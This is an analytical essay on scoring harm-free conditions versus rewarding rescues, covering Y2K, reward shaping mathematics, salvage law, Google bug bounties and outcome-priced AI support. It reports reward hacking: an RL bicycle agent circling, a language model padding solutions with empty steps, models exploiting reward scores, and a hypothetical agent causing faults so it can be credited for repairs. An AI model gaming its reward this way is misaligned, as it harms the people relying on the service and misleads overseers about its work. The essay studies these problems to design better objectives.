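# Rewarding harm-free conditions or rewarding rescues: why prevention earns little credit

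## Two things an objective can score: conditions and remedial acts

Anyone who assigns work to a person, an organisation or a machine needs a rule for judging how well it was done. Managers call this rule a target, and artificial intelligence researchers call it an objective or a performance measure. When the work is to protect against harm such as fires, disease or computer failures, the rule can score the condition of the world, meaning how much harm there is and how long it lasts, or it can score the acts that remedy harm once it has appeared. The choice matters because a rule that counts fires put out gives no credit to someone who prevents a fire.

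Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, ask how to judge an agent (anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them) whose job is to vacuum a dirty floor. They suggest measuring the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, and then a more refined measure that also includes the electricity it uses and the noise it makes. They warn in a footnote that if the score is the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. Including electricity and noise would not help much, because vacuuming imported dirt makes no more noise than vacuuming any other dirt. The owner wants a clean floor, but, as they admit, measuring how clean a floor is takes more trouble than weighing dirt.

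An objective should reward harm-free conditions, but these are hard to measure. Remedial acts are easier to count, so an objective that scores them is simpler to build but rewards the wrong thing.

### State-based and event-based objectives

A *state-based objective* scores the condition of the world over time, for example by counting days without an outage. An *event-based objective* counts remedial acts, such as outage repairs. Most protective jobs allow either. The people who run a website can count the outages they repair or the hours the site works. A support desk can count the tickets it closes or the customers who have no problem to report. A security team can count the vulnerabilities it patches or the systems that no intruder has breached.

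The word "event" can mislead here, because a tally of breaches also counts events but belongs with the state-based scores, since those events are harms. The classification depends on whether the number goes up when things go wrong or when somebody fixes them.

Once an outage has begun, repairing it improves both scores, which is probably why people swap one for the other. The two scores can rank agents differently when the agents can influence how many outages there are. Suppose that in a year of 8,760 hours one team's site goes down twelve times, and the team restores it in an hour each time, while another team's site never goes down. The first team scores higher on repairs, twelve to zero, but lower on hours of service, 8,748 to 8,760. The difference in hours is only about 0.14 per cent, and the second team may have been lucky, so the state-based score is more awkward to use even in this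 made-up example.

### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

The complaint that prevention earns no thanks is often called the "prevention paradox", but the phrase originally meant something quite different. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced it in 1981 to describe how a preventive measure can bring large benefits to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. In one of Rose's examples, data from the long-running heart study at Framingham, Massachusetts, implied that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would remove about 30 per cent of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. Yet most of the people who changed their habits would have stayed well for years anyway, so each could expect only a small gain. That follows from the arithmetic, and would hold even if everybody could see afterwards exactly which deaths the measure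 had averted.

In its popular meaning, the prevention paradox, also called the preparedness paradox, is that successful prevention can look like an overreaction afterwards. Business Insider's *Germany's coronavirus lead said the country's restrictions worked so well* (2020) reported that in April 2020 the virologist Christian Drosten, Germany's leading coronavirus expert, said the country was living through this paradox because it had held the virus back so well that the public now thought the government had overreacted. *The paradox of prevention* says that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens", a line its author first published in the BMJ, a medical journal, in 1996. *The rule of rescue*, by the same author in The Conversation, observes that everyone who needs health care has a name, and nearly always a family, whereas nobody can name one person whom a preventive policy is sure to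 benefit. It then imagines a hospital drama about prevention, in which viewers tune in each week to learn whether a patient's blood pressure is still down.

Rose also knew about this difficulty, and remarked in 1985 that preventive medicine produces few grateful patients, but he used *prevention paradox* for a separate, epidemiological point. Public-health researchers still use the phrase in Rose's sense, as *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* does in 2026. From here on, *prevention paradox* has its popular meaning, that successful prevention leaves nothing to see and so earns little credit, and *Rose's prevention paradox* refers to the epidemiological point.

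### The year 2000 computer problem

The usual example of the prevention paradox is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate an age, an expiry date or a bill. Thomas (2017) reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $500 billion finding and correcting such code, but warns that the evidence for the figure is thin. Little of consequence went wrong on 1 January 2000.

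John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, argued that month in an interview, transcribed as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that the quiet showed the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been slight. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted and that, for all but a few critical systems, waiting and fixing whatever broke would have been cheaper. We would expect a quiet New Year if either man were right, so the quiet is not evidence for one account over the other.

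An outsider might look instead at places that had done little. Quiggin points to Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and to the small businesses and schools that had made no preparations. Few of them had any trouble. Thomas, who had led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte and so had a stake in the answer, argues that late starters benefited from the work of early ones. By the time they began, suppliers had corrected their products, and automatic tools had cut the price of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Quiggin had already objected that arguments of this kind conflict with the claim that safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, and that they imply Australia should have waited too.

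However, Italy is a poor substitute for a country that spent nothing. According to figures in Thomas's lecture, it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line (a crude stand-in for the number of computers), about half the US figure of $195.

Tests on equipment that nobody had yet repaired are more informative, and their results were mixed. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set the clocks in its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only a tenth used dates, and 4 per cent of those, about three machines, had faults, any one of which could have stopped a production line. In late 1998, 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, were forecast to fail; a year later, analysis of test results put the rate at 0.001 per cent, according to the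 Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). So the fault was real, but far rarer in this sort of equipment than forecast. Thomas himself accepts that suppliers, consultants and others exaggerated the threat somewhat. These tests are little guide to payroll and accounting software, where a two-digit date could do damage without stopping any machine.

Outsiders also lacked a full count of the failures. The Senate committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report their problems. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In one of the worst British failures, a pathology system used at nine hospitals had been getting mothers' dates of birth wrong since January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant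 women had received incorrect test results. The error was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

Hardly anyone checked afterwards whether the Y2K spending had been justified. The Senate committee concluded that it was, but based this on forecasts in testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999. Australia spent about A$12 billion nationally and covered it in a 17-page report that, Quiggin complains, did not try to compare benefits with costs. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*, no other agency, public or private, had looked into the question since the Senate report.

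The people who did the Y2K repairs got little thanks. Winter's radio feature *Separating Hype from Reality* quotes Koskinen's view that the only way to be a hero would have been "for half the world to stop and then somehow get it started again". But Y2K prevention was well funded beforehand, which makes it a less tidy example than the people who cite it tend to assume. Quiggin explains the funding well. A manager who argued for waiting risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything failed, whereas a manager who argued for full repairs was safe because a quiet January could always pass for success. When nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, people may fail to credit good prevention or to blame wasteful prevention.

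### Three complaints that people run together

Critics of event-based credit may be making any of three complaints. These are easiest to tell apart in the vacuum cleaner example, where the score is the amount of dirt collected per shift.

An agent that lays a mat at the door keeps the floor cleaner but collects less dirt. Event-based credit doesn't reward this prevention, so even an honest agent that follows its score has no reason to lay the mat.

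Event-based credit also does not penalise delay. Russell and Norvig warn that measuring only the first hour's work would favour agents that start fast and then do little, and they recommend scoring over the long run. That is sensible, but dirt collected in the eighth hour still counts as much as dirt collected in the first. An agent loses no credit for leaving the floor filthy until late afternoon, although the people in the room put up with the dirt all day.

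The load of dirt that arrives each morning is a *self-made fault*, a harm that an agent causes or lets happen so that it can take credit for the repair. For example, an engineer who notices a failing disk may let it bring the site down, because restoring the site earns credit but replacing the disk early does not. This is the most serious of the complaints, because an agent that imports dirt adds harm that would not otherwise have existed, while one that merely neglects prevention leaves the floor no worse than it would have been in an empty house.

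The three complaints should be kept separate, because fixing one may not fix the others. Suppose the owner gives credit for dirt only if the agent removes it within an hour of its landing. The agent then loses credit by delaying, but it still gets none for the mat, and it can still get credit for the morning's delivery of dirt by removing it quickly. Suppose instead that the owner inspects the bag and refuses credit for dirt from outside. The agent then gains nothing by bringing dirt in, if the inspection is good, but it can still leave the rest of the floor until late afternoon. A bonus for each mat would reward only a kind of prevention that the owner had thought of in advance, and the agent could inflate the count by putting mats where nobody walks. Scoring how clean the floor is throughout the day would address all three complaints, if somebody could measure it.

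There are four main positions on what to do about this. The first is to score the condition of the world and let the agent decide how to keep it good. The second is to keep rewarding remedial acts, because an employer can see them, date them and say who performed them. The third, known as *counterfactual credit*, is to reward the difference between what happened and a *baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. The fourth, held by people who distrust any count that the rewarded party reports, is to run drills, watch how the agent copes, and rely on someone's judgement of the work.

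## The case for scoring the condition of the world

An owner who wants a service that works can simply pay for the time it works. Prevention and quick repair then need no rules of their own, because both save good days. Nor does the agent have any reason to cause faults or to pass off its own mistakes as bad luck, since a harmed day costs it the same whoever takes the blame. (It may still gain by hiding a fault altogether, if the owner's instruments would miss it.)

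This kind of score also determines how much prevention is worth doing, which a bonus for preventive acts does not. Nobody has to assign a separate value to maintenance. Suppose taking a website down for one planned day would avert a two-day fault. The agent gains a day of uptime by doing it. If the fault would have lasted only half a day, the agent would lose half a day and should leave the site alone.

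Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, rests on a much broader version of this idea. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) calls it the "reward hypothesis", the claim that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. Murphy adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals. Protecting a website doesn't require so broad a claim. Somebody only has to decide how good each condition of the site is, and then find out which condition it is in.

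### Three agents over 100 days

Imagine three agents, each looking after an identical website for 100 days. Every site is working when the contract begins and when it ends.

The repairer does nothing to prevent faults and faces ten of them, each of which spoils two days before the repair takes effect. The preventer maintains the site well and faces only one such fault. The fault-maker breaks the site one day, repairs it the next, and repeats this until the contract ends.

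| Agent | Faults | Repairs | Harm-free days | Repairs minus faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairer | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Preventer | 1 | 1 | 98 | 0 |
| Fault-maker | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Ranking the agents by repairs puts the fault-maker first and the preventer last. Ranking them by harm-free days gives exactly the opposite order.

An owner who notices the fault-maker's trick might subtract a point for each fault. Agents then gain nothing by breaking things, but all three score zero because each of them repaired everything that went wrong. The preventer gets the same score as the fault-maker despite delivering nearly twice as many good days. The score also doesn't depend on how long each fault lasts. If the repairer took eight days to fix each fault instead of two, the site would work for only 20 of the 100 days, and the repairer would still score zero.

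The tie depends on giving faults and repairs equal weight. If the owner deducted two points for each fault and added one for each repair, the scores would be −10, −1 and −50, in the right order. But each repaired fault would then lower the agent's score by one point, so the owner would in effect be counting harms, and a slow repair would still score the same as a fast one.

### Why counting only improvements pays for cycles

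Some notation helps show that these results are not specific to the example. Let s be a state of the world, with s₀ the state at the start, s₁ the state after one day, and so on. Let P(s) be a number that measures how good state s is. In the example, P(s) is 1 if the site is working and 0 if not.

A score that counts only improvements adds P(sₜ) − P(sₜ₋₁) for each day t if the difference is positive, and nothing otherwise. When the site goes down, P falls from 1 to 0 but the agent loses nothing, and when the site comes back, the agent gains a point. The agent can therefore keep earning points by taking the site down and restoring it as many times as time allows. When P can only be 1 or 0, this score equals the number of repairs.

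Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest of each circle.

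Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the mistake in the bicycle example with simple numbers. A rider moves along a row of positions with a goal at one end. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains a point. A rider who repeats this enough times earns more than the goal is worth. If the designer also takes away 3 points for each step back, going forward and back loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

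*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar case, in which a football-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

### What signed changes add up to

The obvious repair is a *signed-change score*, which adds points when the world improves and subtracts the same number when it worsens. Over 100 days the total is

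[P(s₁) − P(s₀)] + [P(s₂) − P(s₁)] + … + [P(s₁₀₀) − P(s₉₉)].

P(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every other term except the first and the last. What remains is

P(s₁₀₀) − P(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum, so the agent gains nothing from a cycle that ends where it began. But the days in between drop out of the score. All three agents started and finished with a working site, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that let the site fail on the first day and repaired it on the hundredth would also score 0.

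Measuring goodness more finely still earns prevention no credit if the reward is the undiscounted signed change in P. Suppose P falls to 0.5 when a disk starts to fail, even though the site is still up. An agent that replaces the disk early loses half a point and then gains it back. An agent that waits loses half a point, loses the other half when the site goes down, and gains a whole point for the repair. Both agents finish with a total of zero.

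For some jobs this doesn't matter. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's sales database from six months of messy records. They created each task by constructing the correct answer and then corrupting it, so they could score how much of the work was right after every turn, from 0 to 1. The score rises as the agent completes stages and falls if it destroys finished work. The agent's reward is one point for passing the final check plus a quarter of the sum of the changes in this score. Since the untouched files score zero, those changes add up to the final score. An agent that damages its own work and then repairs it therefore earns the same as one that reaches the same result directly.

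Hu and colleagues wanted the extra reward because agents rarely finish such tasks. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task, and the agent learns from the differences. If an agent succeeds one time in twenty and only success is rewarded, about 66 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the agent learns nothing from them. Scoring progress allows the method to compare failed attempts too. After training, their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28 per cent of the computing and mathematics tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam within five attempts. It solved 65 per cent more tasks than the model they started from and matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, though the gain reflects new training tasks as well as the reward.

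Their agents arrive after the damage, and nobody relies on the database while they work, so a score based on the final state misses little. But a day of failure on a live website harms its users, and a later repair cannot undo that harm.

### Discounting restores some credit for prevention

Designers of learning systems often give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They choose a *discount factor* g between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward by g for each step of delay, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by g².

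This means that scoring signed changes penalizes the agent more the longer the site stays down. Suppose the site goes down today and comes back tomorrow. The loss counts in full, as −1, but the recovery counts only as g, so the agent ends up 1 − g worse off. If g is 0.99, a one-day fault lowers its total reward by 0.01, and a two-day fault lowers it by 1 − g², or 0.0199.

The same thing happens in the full sum. If the work continues indefinitely and P stays within fixed limits, the discounted signed changes are

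[P(s₁) − P(s₀)] + g[P(s₂) − P(s₁)] + g²[P(s₃) − P(s₂)] + …

Here P(s₁) appears once at full value and once multiplied by −g, which leaves (1 − g)P(s₁). P(s₂) appears once multiplied by g and once by −g², which leaves g(1 − g)P(s₂). Collecting all the terms in this way gives

−P(s₀) + (1 − g)[P(s₁) + gP(s₂) + g²P(s₃) + …].

The agent cannot change P(s₀), because the world was already in that state when it arrived. The part in brackets is the discounted sum of how good the world is from then on, which is a state-based objective. The factor 1 − g only scales it down.

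Discounted signed changes therefore rank the three agents correctly. If each agent repeated its pattern forever, with the harmed days at the start of each cycle and g at 0.99, the fault-maker would score about −0.50, the repairer −0.21 and the preventer −0.03. Each score is close to the negative of the share of days the agent's site is broken.

But an owner shouldn't rely too heavily on this. With g at 0.99, the fault-maker loses only 0.01 points for a one-day fault. If the owner also gave even 0.02 points for each repair, the fault-maker would again gain more than it lost.

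The contract must also have no foreseeable end. If scoring stopped after 100 days, the state of the site on the last day would carry about 37 per cent of the weight, so an agent could neglect the site for 99 days, repair it on the hundredth and still earn more than a third of the credit for a perfect record.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Researchers call it *reward shaping* when they add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal that it would seldom reach by chance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their answer covers any bonus of the form

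gP(s′) − P(s),

where s is the state before a step and s′ the state after it. P can be any function of the state, and they call it a *potential*, as physicists do with height or voltage. They proved that adding such a bonus to the original reward doesn't alter which policies are optimal, a policy being a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The reason is another telescoping sum. Over an endless run the bonuses add up to

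[gP(s₁) − P(s₀)] + g[gP(s₂) − P(s₁)] + g²[gP(s₃) − P(s₂)] + … = −P(s₀),

because each later term cancels exactly. Starting from a given state, every policy therefore loses the same amount, P(s₀), and whichever was best remains the best. As Klassen points out, a policy that was nearly the best also stays nearly the best. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, to which Ng and colleagues added a partial converse.

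Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) state that converse in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*. For any bonus that lacks this form, there is an environment and an original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in some settings. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping with no such guarantee.

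The bonus differs from a discounted signed change only in the g in front of P(s′), but that g removes all the credit for prevention. A plain signed change in effect penalizes the agent for the time the site is down, and the extra g cancels that penalty. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) disclaims any guarantee for its own shaping rewards, partly because they leave out the discount correction.

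So potential-based shaping doesn't change how preventers rank against other agents, which depends on the original reward. Suppose the owner of the website gives a point for each repair, then adds shaping based on whether the site is up. The fault-maker still scores highest, because the shaping subtracts the same amount from every agent's total. If the original reward is always zero, the agents tie with or without shaping. The preventer comes first only if the original reward already gives points for harm-free days, and then it would have come first without shaping.

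The guarantee may not hold when a run has a fixed number of steps. Forbes and colleagues explain that over N steps the bonuses add up to gᴺP(s_N) − P(s₀), where s_N is the final state. The agent can influence that state, so the bonus may change its best policy. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the last step. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final term to reward partial progress even when an agent fails. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) follows the original method, combining a reward for success with a potential-based term for progress.

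Shaping can still help an agent *learn* to prevent harm, provided the original reward values the harm-free state. Replacing a failing disk may bring no visible benefit for weeks, so the agent may never connect the benefit with the replacement. Klassen suggests that a good potential approximates the value of a state, which is the total reward the best policy could expect from that state onwards. A site with a failing disk has a lower value than one with a sound disk, even while both sites are up, so replacing the disk brings an immediate bonus. The bonus only cancels an earlier penalty for the disk's decline, but it comes soon enough for the agent to connect it with the replacement.

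Designers can also reward only the final result and let the system learn useful habits from that. Yi and Song (2026) did this in *HarnessMDP* with a controller that tells a language-model agent when to look something up, check its work, revise or submit. They proved that a bonus for particular acts can change which policy is best, and warned that rewarding checks or revisions may encourage unnecessary ones. Their controller is rewarded only for the quality of the finished task, so it checks more often only if checking tends to accompany better work. Average quality rose by 18.2 percentage points on retail customer-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10 on coding, although each test used only 20 tasks.

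That is encouraging for rewarding results rather than acts, but Yi and Song scored how each task ended, which is easier than scoring how a service fares over months. Their controller also learned from a fixed collection of recorded runs, and they acknowledge that it cannot learn a strategy missing from them. If a record came entirely from repairers, scoring harm-free days could favour the quickest repairs in it, but could hardly teach an agent to replace disks early, because the record would contain no examples of that.

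### Luck and the length of the job

A state-based score rewards luck. Suppose two equally skilled teams each face random faults, averaging five per 100 days. In about 42 per cent of 100-day periods, one team will have at least three more faults than the other. If each fault lasts two days, that team loses at least six more harm-free days than the other through bad luck alone.

Luck matters less for a program that trains on thousands of simulated runs, because it largely averages out. A company that judges a team on a single year needs a baseline to separate the team's contribution from its luck.

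Adding up good days also assumes that the agent cannot change how many days there are. This is reasonable for a website with a fixed contract, but it fails for a task that ought to finish. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems. A second model scored the soundness of each reasoning step, and the small model's reward was the sum of those scores plus a reward for a correct answer. It learned to pad its solutions with empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example the sensible steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98 and the nonsense between 0.12 and 0.20, but every score was above zero, so each extra step added to the total, which reached 146.42. The model ended up less accurate than one trained on correct answers alone.

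One of their remedies is to reward each step with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that the sum telescopes and padding no longer raises the total. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes another, which values a step by the lowest reward still to come instead of the sum, because padding cannot raise a minimum. Neither change would suit the website, where each additional good day has value and the agent cannot invent more of them.

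A model can also err by doing too little. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics have exploited their scores without giving better answers, some by inserting many correct but unnecessary steps and others by taking extremely few.

### A closed service has no failures

Suppose a fourth agent takes over the website and closes it on the first day. If the owner counts days without a failure, this agent scores 100 and beats the preventer. P is a poor choice here because it measures the absence of harm and leaves out the service that people wanted. If the owner counted the hours the site served its visitors instead, the closed site would score zero.

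An owner can score both the days the site is open and the days harm occurs. Suppose each open day adds 1 point and each harmed day subtracts h points. Over 100 days the preventer scores 100 − 2h, the repairer 100 − 20h and the fault-maker 100 − 50h, while a closed site scores 0. The fault-maker does better than closure only if h is below 2, the repairer only if h is below 5, and the preventer only if h is below 50. If a harmed day is fifty times as bad as an open day is good, closing the site may be right. Counting only failures is wrong because closure then scores best however small the harm.

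Someone still has to choose h, and the agents have a stake in the choice. An agent can also suppress activity a little at a time, by turning away the customers whose requests are hardest to serve or by blocking software updates that might go wrong. The owner can deter this only by including those customers and updates in P, which takes some foresight. An owner who rewards the condition of the world doesn't have to list every useful preventive act, but must still list everything about the world that is worth keeping.

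## The case for paying for visible acts of remedy

An owner who pays for repairs doesn't need to list everything worth preserving. If a website goes down at nine and someone restores it at ten, the owner can use a log to check who did the work and when, and pay that afternoon. To pay for harm-free days, the owner must wait for them to pass, and may then find that a good record was mostly luck.

Payment per repair also moves the risk of failure to the supplier. A consultant who charges by the hour is paid the same whether or not the repair works, but one who charges per repair bears the cost of failed attempts. That suits a buyer who can't tell in advance whether the supplier is any good.

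Some defenders add a moral argument, that people in danger now have a claim on our help that the unknown beneficiaries of a precaution lack. The sailors whom better maintenance would keep out of the water, for example, can't be identified. The treaty reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1989 International Convention on Salvage* (1989) recognises a claim of this kind. It requires a ship's captain to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, unless doing so would seriously endanger the captain's own ship or the people on it. But this argument only justifies having rescuers. It doesn't show that they should be paid for each rescue, and under the same treaty people saved from the sea owe their rescuers no payment.

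The practical arguments are stronger, and they are easiest to judge in trades that already pay this way.

### Google's bug bounties

A bug bounty is a payment a company offers to outsiders who report security flaws in its software. The company pays for each flaw, so this is event-based pay, but a good report arrives before any intruder has used the flaw. The company then fixes the code, which protects the people whose data it handles. Event-based pay can therefore buy prevention, if the prevention comes in separate pieces that a reviewer can check.

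In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after hardly changing the programme's rewards since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all working at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. They counted each distinct flaw once and used as a comparison two Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed.

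| Flaws reported per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% |
| Comparison programmes, all flaws | 14.9 | 16.5 | +11% |

After Google raised its rewards, researchers went from reporting roughly one flaw every three months in its most sensitive systems, where rewards rose most, to more than three a month. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive, and experienced researchers moved from mid-value targets to the most valuable ones. Multiplying the number of flaws by the average payment suggests that Google's spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 a month to $202,000.

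Researchers responded to the money, though the evidence is stronger for serious flaws than for the total. When Wang and colleagues looked for a sudden jump in July 2024 instead of comparing averages, they found one for the most sensitive systems but no statistically reliable one for flaws overall. When they excluded Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October, the rise in the total disappeared but the rise in high-value flaws remained.

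None of this shows whether Google's software became safer, because nobody knows how many flaws it contained, and engineers were adding new code throughout. Wang and colleagues also don't know how many of the reported flaws Google's own staff would have found anyway. Reports about the most sensitive systems tapered off later in 2025, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining flaws may have become harder to find. If so, the programme was succeeding, but anyone judging it by the number of reports would have thought it was declining. Other explanations are possible, since by then AI tools were flooding such programmes with reports and rival companies had raised their own rewards.

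### Salvage and "no cure, no pay"

Ship rescuers have worked under event-based pay for much longer. A *salvor*, someone who saves a ship or its cargo from danger at sea, traditionally earns a reward only if the rescue succeeds. Governments wrote this rule, known as "no cure, no pay", into a treaty in 1910.

Salvage law solves a bargaining problem. A sinking ship may have only one tug within reach, whose captain could demand almost the whole value of the ship, or the two captains could haggle until it sank. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, argued that the law can stand in for the contract the parties would have made if they could have bargained calmly beforehand. A court sets the reward afterwards, so the salvor can start work at once.

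The reward must also cover the rescues that fail. If an attempt costs $1 million and one in four succeeds, salvors need at least $4 million for each success, or they will leave the trade. The owner of a rescued ship may think this is an extravagant price for a few days' towing.

The 1989 salvage treaty, which replaced the one from 1910, lists ten factors for a tribunal to weigh when setting the reward, including the value saved, the danger, the salvor's skill, the promptness of the help and the readiness of the equipment. Paying more for greater danger gives a salvor some reason to arrive late, which the credit for promptness counteracts. Because readiness also counts, a successful rescue helps pay for the months a tug spends waiting in port.

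Two further rules deal with people who might profit from the danger. Under the Centre for International Law's text, a tribunal may reduce or refuse payment to the extent that the salvor's own fault or neglect made the rescue necessary or more difficult. A tug's owner can't count on a reward for towing in a ship that the tug rammed. The second rule allows no salvage reward for merely performing a contract made before the danger arose, which generally rules out the crew. The engineer who lets a failing disk bring the site down is in much the same position as a sailor who ignores a leak and then mans the pumps, who would receive only ordinary wages under salvage law.

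These rules depend on someone proving what happened, which may be difficult if the evidence has sunk. Still, they remove most of the profit from fixing faults that the rescuer caused, without requiring anyone to measure how safe the sea is.

### Paying for pollution that never happened

"No cure, no pay" worked less well once ships carried large amounts of oil. IMO's *International Convention on Salvage*, a summary by the United Nations shipping agency, gives the example of a salvor who tows a damaged tanker away from a sensitive coast and may prevent a disaster, but earns nothing because the ship and its cargo are then lost.

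Even the reward for success might be too small to justify an attempt, because it can't exceed the value of the property saved. Suppose a damaged tanker and its cargo are worth $3 million, and a rescue would cost $1 million and have a one in four chance of success. If the tribunal awarded the salvor the full $3 million for succeeding, the attempt would still bring in only $750,000 on average. A salvor who cared only about money would stay in port, even if the oil could do $100 million of damage to the coast.

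The 1989 treaty tried to fix this in two ways. Tribunals could now count the salvor's efforts to protect the environment when setting the ordinary reward. If that reward was too small, a salvor who had worked on a ship that threatened the environment could claim *special compensation*. This covered the salvor's expenses, plus a bonus if the work had prevented or limited environmental damage. The bonus was normally capped at 30 per cent of expenses, but could reach 100 per cent in exceptional cases.

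To recover expenses, the salvor needed only a reasonable belief that the environment was in danger. To get the bonus, the salvor had to prove that damage would probably have occurred without the rescue. Bishop (2018), in *The Development of Environmental Salvage and Review of the Salvage Convention 1989*, describes a small ship that ran onto rocks in northern Scotland. It leaked about 30 tonnes of fuel, and the salvors removed the remaining 45 before the ship was lost. The arbitrator paid their expenses but refused the bonus, because the first 30 tonnes had done no harm and he wasn't convinced that the other 45 would have.

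Salvors kept the *Castor*, which was carrying 30,000 tons of petroleum, from running aground in Spain after six countries had refused it shelter. An arbitrator accepted that a grounding might have killed some birds and fish. He again refused the bonus because the treaty covers only "substantial" damage, and he thought the harm would have been too limited to qualify.

Both decisions may have been correct. A bonus for any oil kept out of the water would have overpaid salvors when the oil was harmless. But salvors had to decide whether to send a tug long before experts could debate the oil's effects on plankton. Calculating even their expenses could mean examining a company's entire accounts. Bishop, a consultant at a shipping law firm, calls the process time-consuming, cumbersome, expensive and uncertain.

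In 1999 salvors and insurers agreed on a simpler scheme, called SCOPIC, which the parties could add to a standard salvage contract. It pays a fixed daily rate for people, tugs and equipment, plus 25 per cent. Arbitrators had been awarding an average bonus of 26 per cent, so the flat 25 per cent was about right overall, though too high for some rescues and too low for others. Nobody has to prove that pollution would have happened. By April 2011 salvors had used the scheme in 255 of 1,085 cases under the standard contract, and only seven disputes about it had gone to arbitration.

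SCOPIC settled the argument over the value of averted harm by paying salvors a daily rate for their work instead. Because the salvor is paid by time, like the hourly consultant, the shipowner may send a representative to watch the operation and report every day. If the ordinary reward turns out to be larger than the SCOPIC payment, the salvor must give up part of that reward, which discourages salvors from using the scheme when they don't need it.

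### AI customer support sold by the resolution

Software companies have recently begun to sell AI on terms like the salvor's. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23 per cent of companies building AI products charged by the outcome, up from 18 per cent six months earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has offered some large customers similar terms.

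Intercom, which makes customer-support software, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers. It charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom set this price when it expected each resolution to cost $1.21, so it was absorbing a loss that its clients would otherwise have had to cover. This gave Intercom good reason to make Fin better and cheaper to run, and it later made money on Fin.

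Intercom often has to guess whether a customer is satisfied, whereas a shipowner can see whether the ship is afloat. According to Fin's pricing page, a customer can confirm a resolution by writing a message such as "Ok thanks". If the customer stops replying for 24 hours after Fin's last answer, Intercom counts this as an *assumed resolution* and charges the same $0.99 as for a confirmed one. It doesn't charge when the customer asks for a person, or when Fin's last message was a question. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period.

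But silence can also mean that the customer has given up. Sher confirms in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin notices the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. In the forum post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom client bosbeest (2025) describes checking 40 conversations from the previous four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 as resolved by Fin, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved nine of them. That leaves seven, a resolution rate of 17.5 per cent instead of the 40 per cent Intercom reported. If Intercom charged for all 16, each problem Fin solved cost about $2.26.

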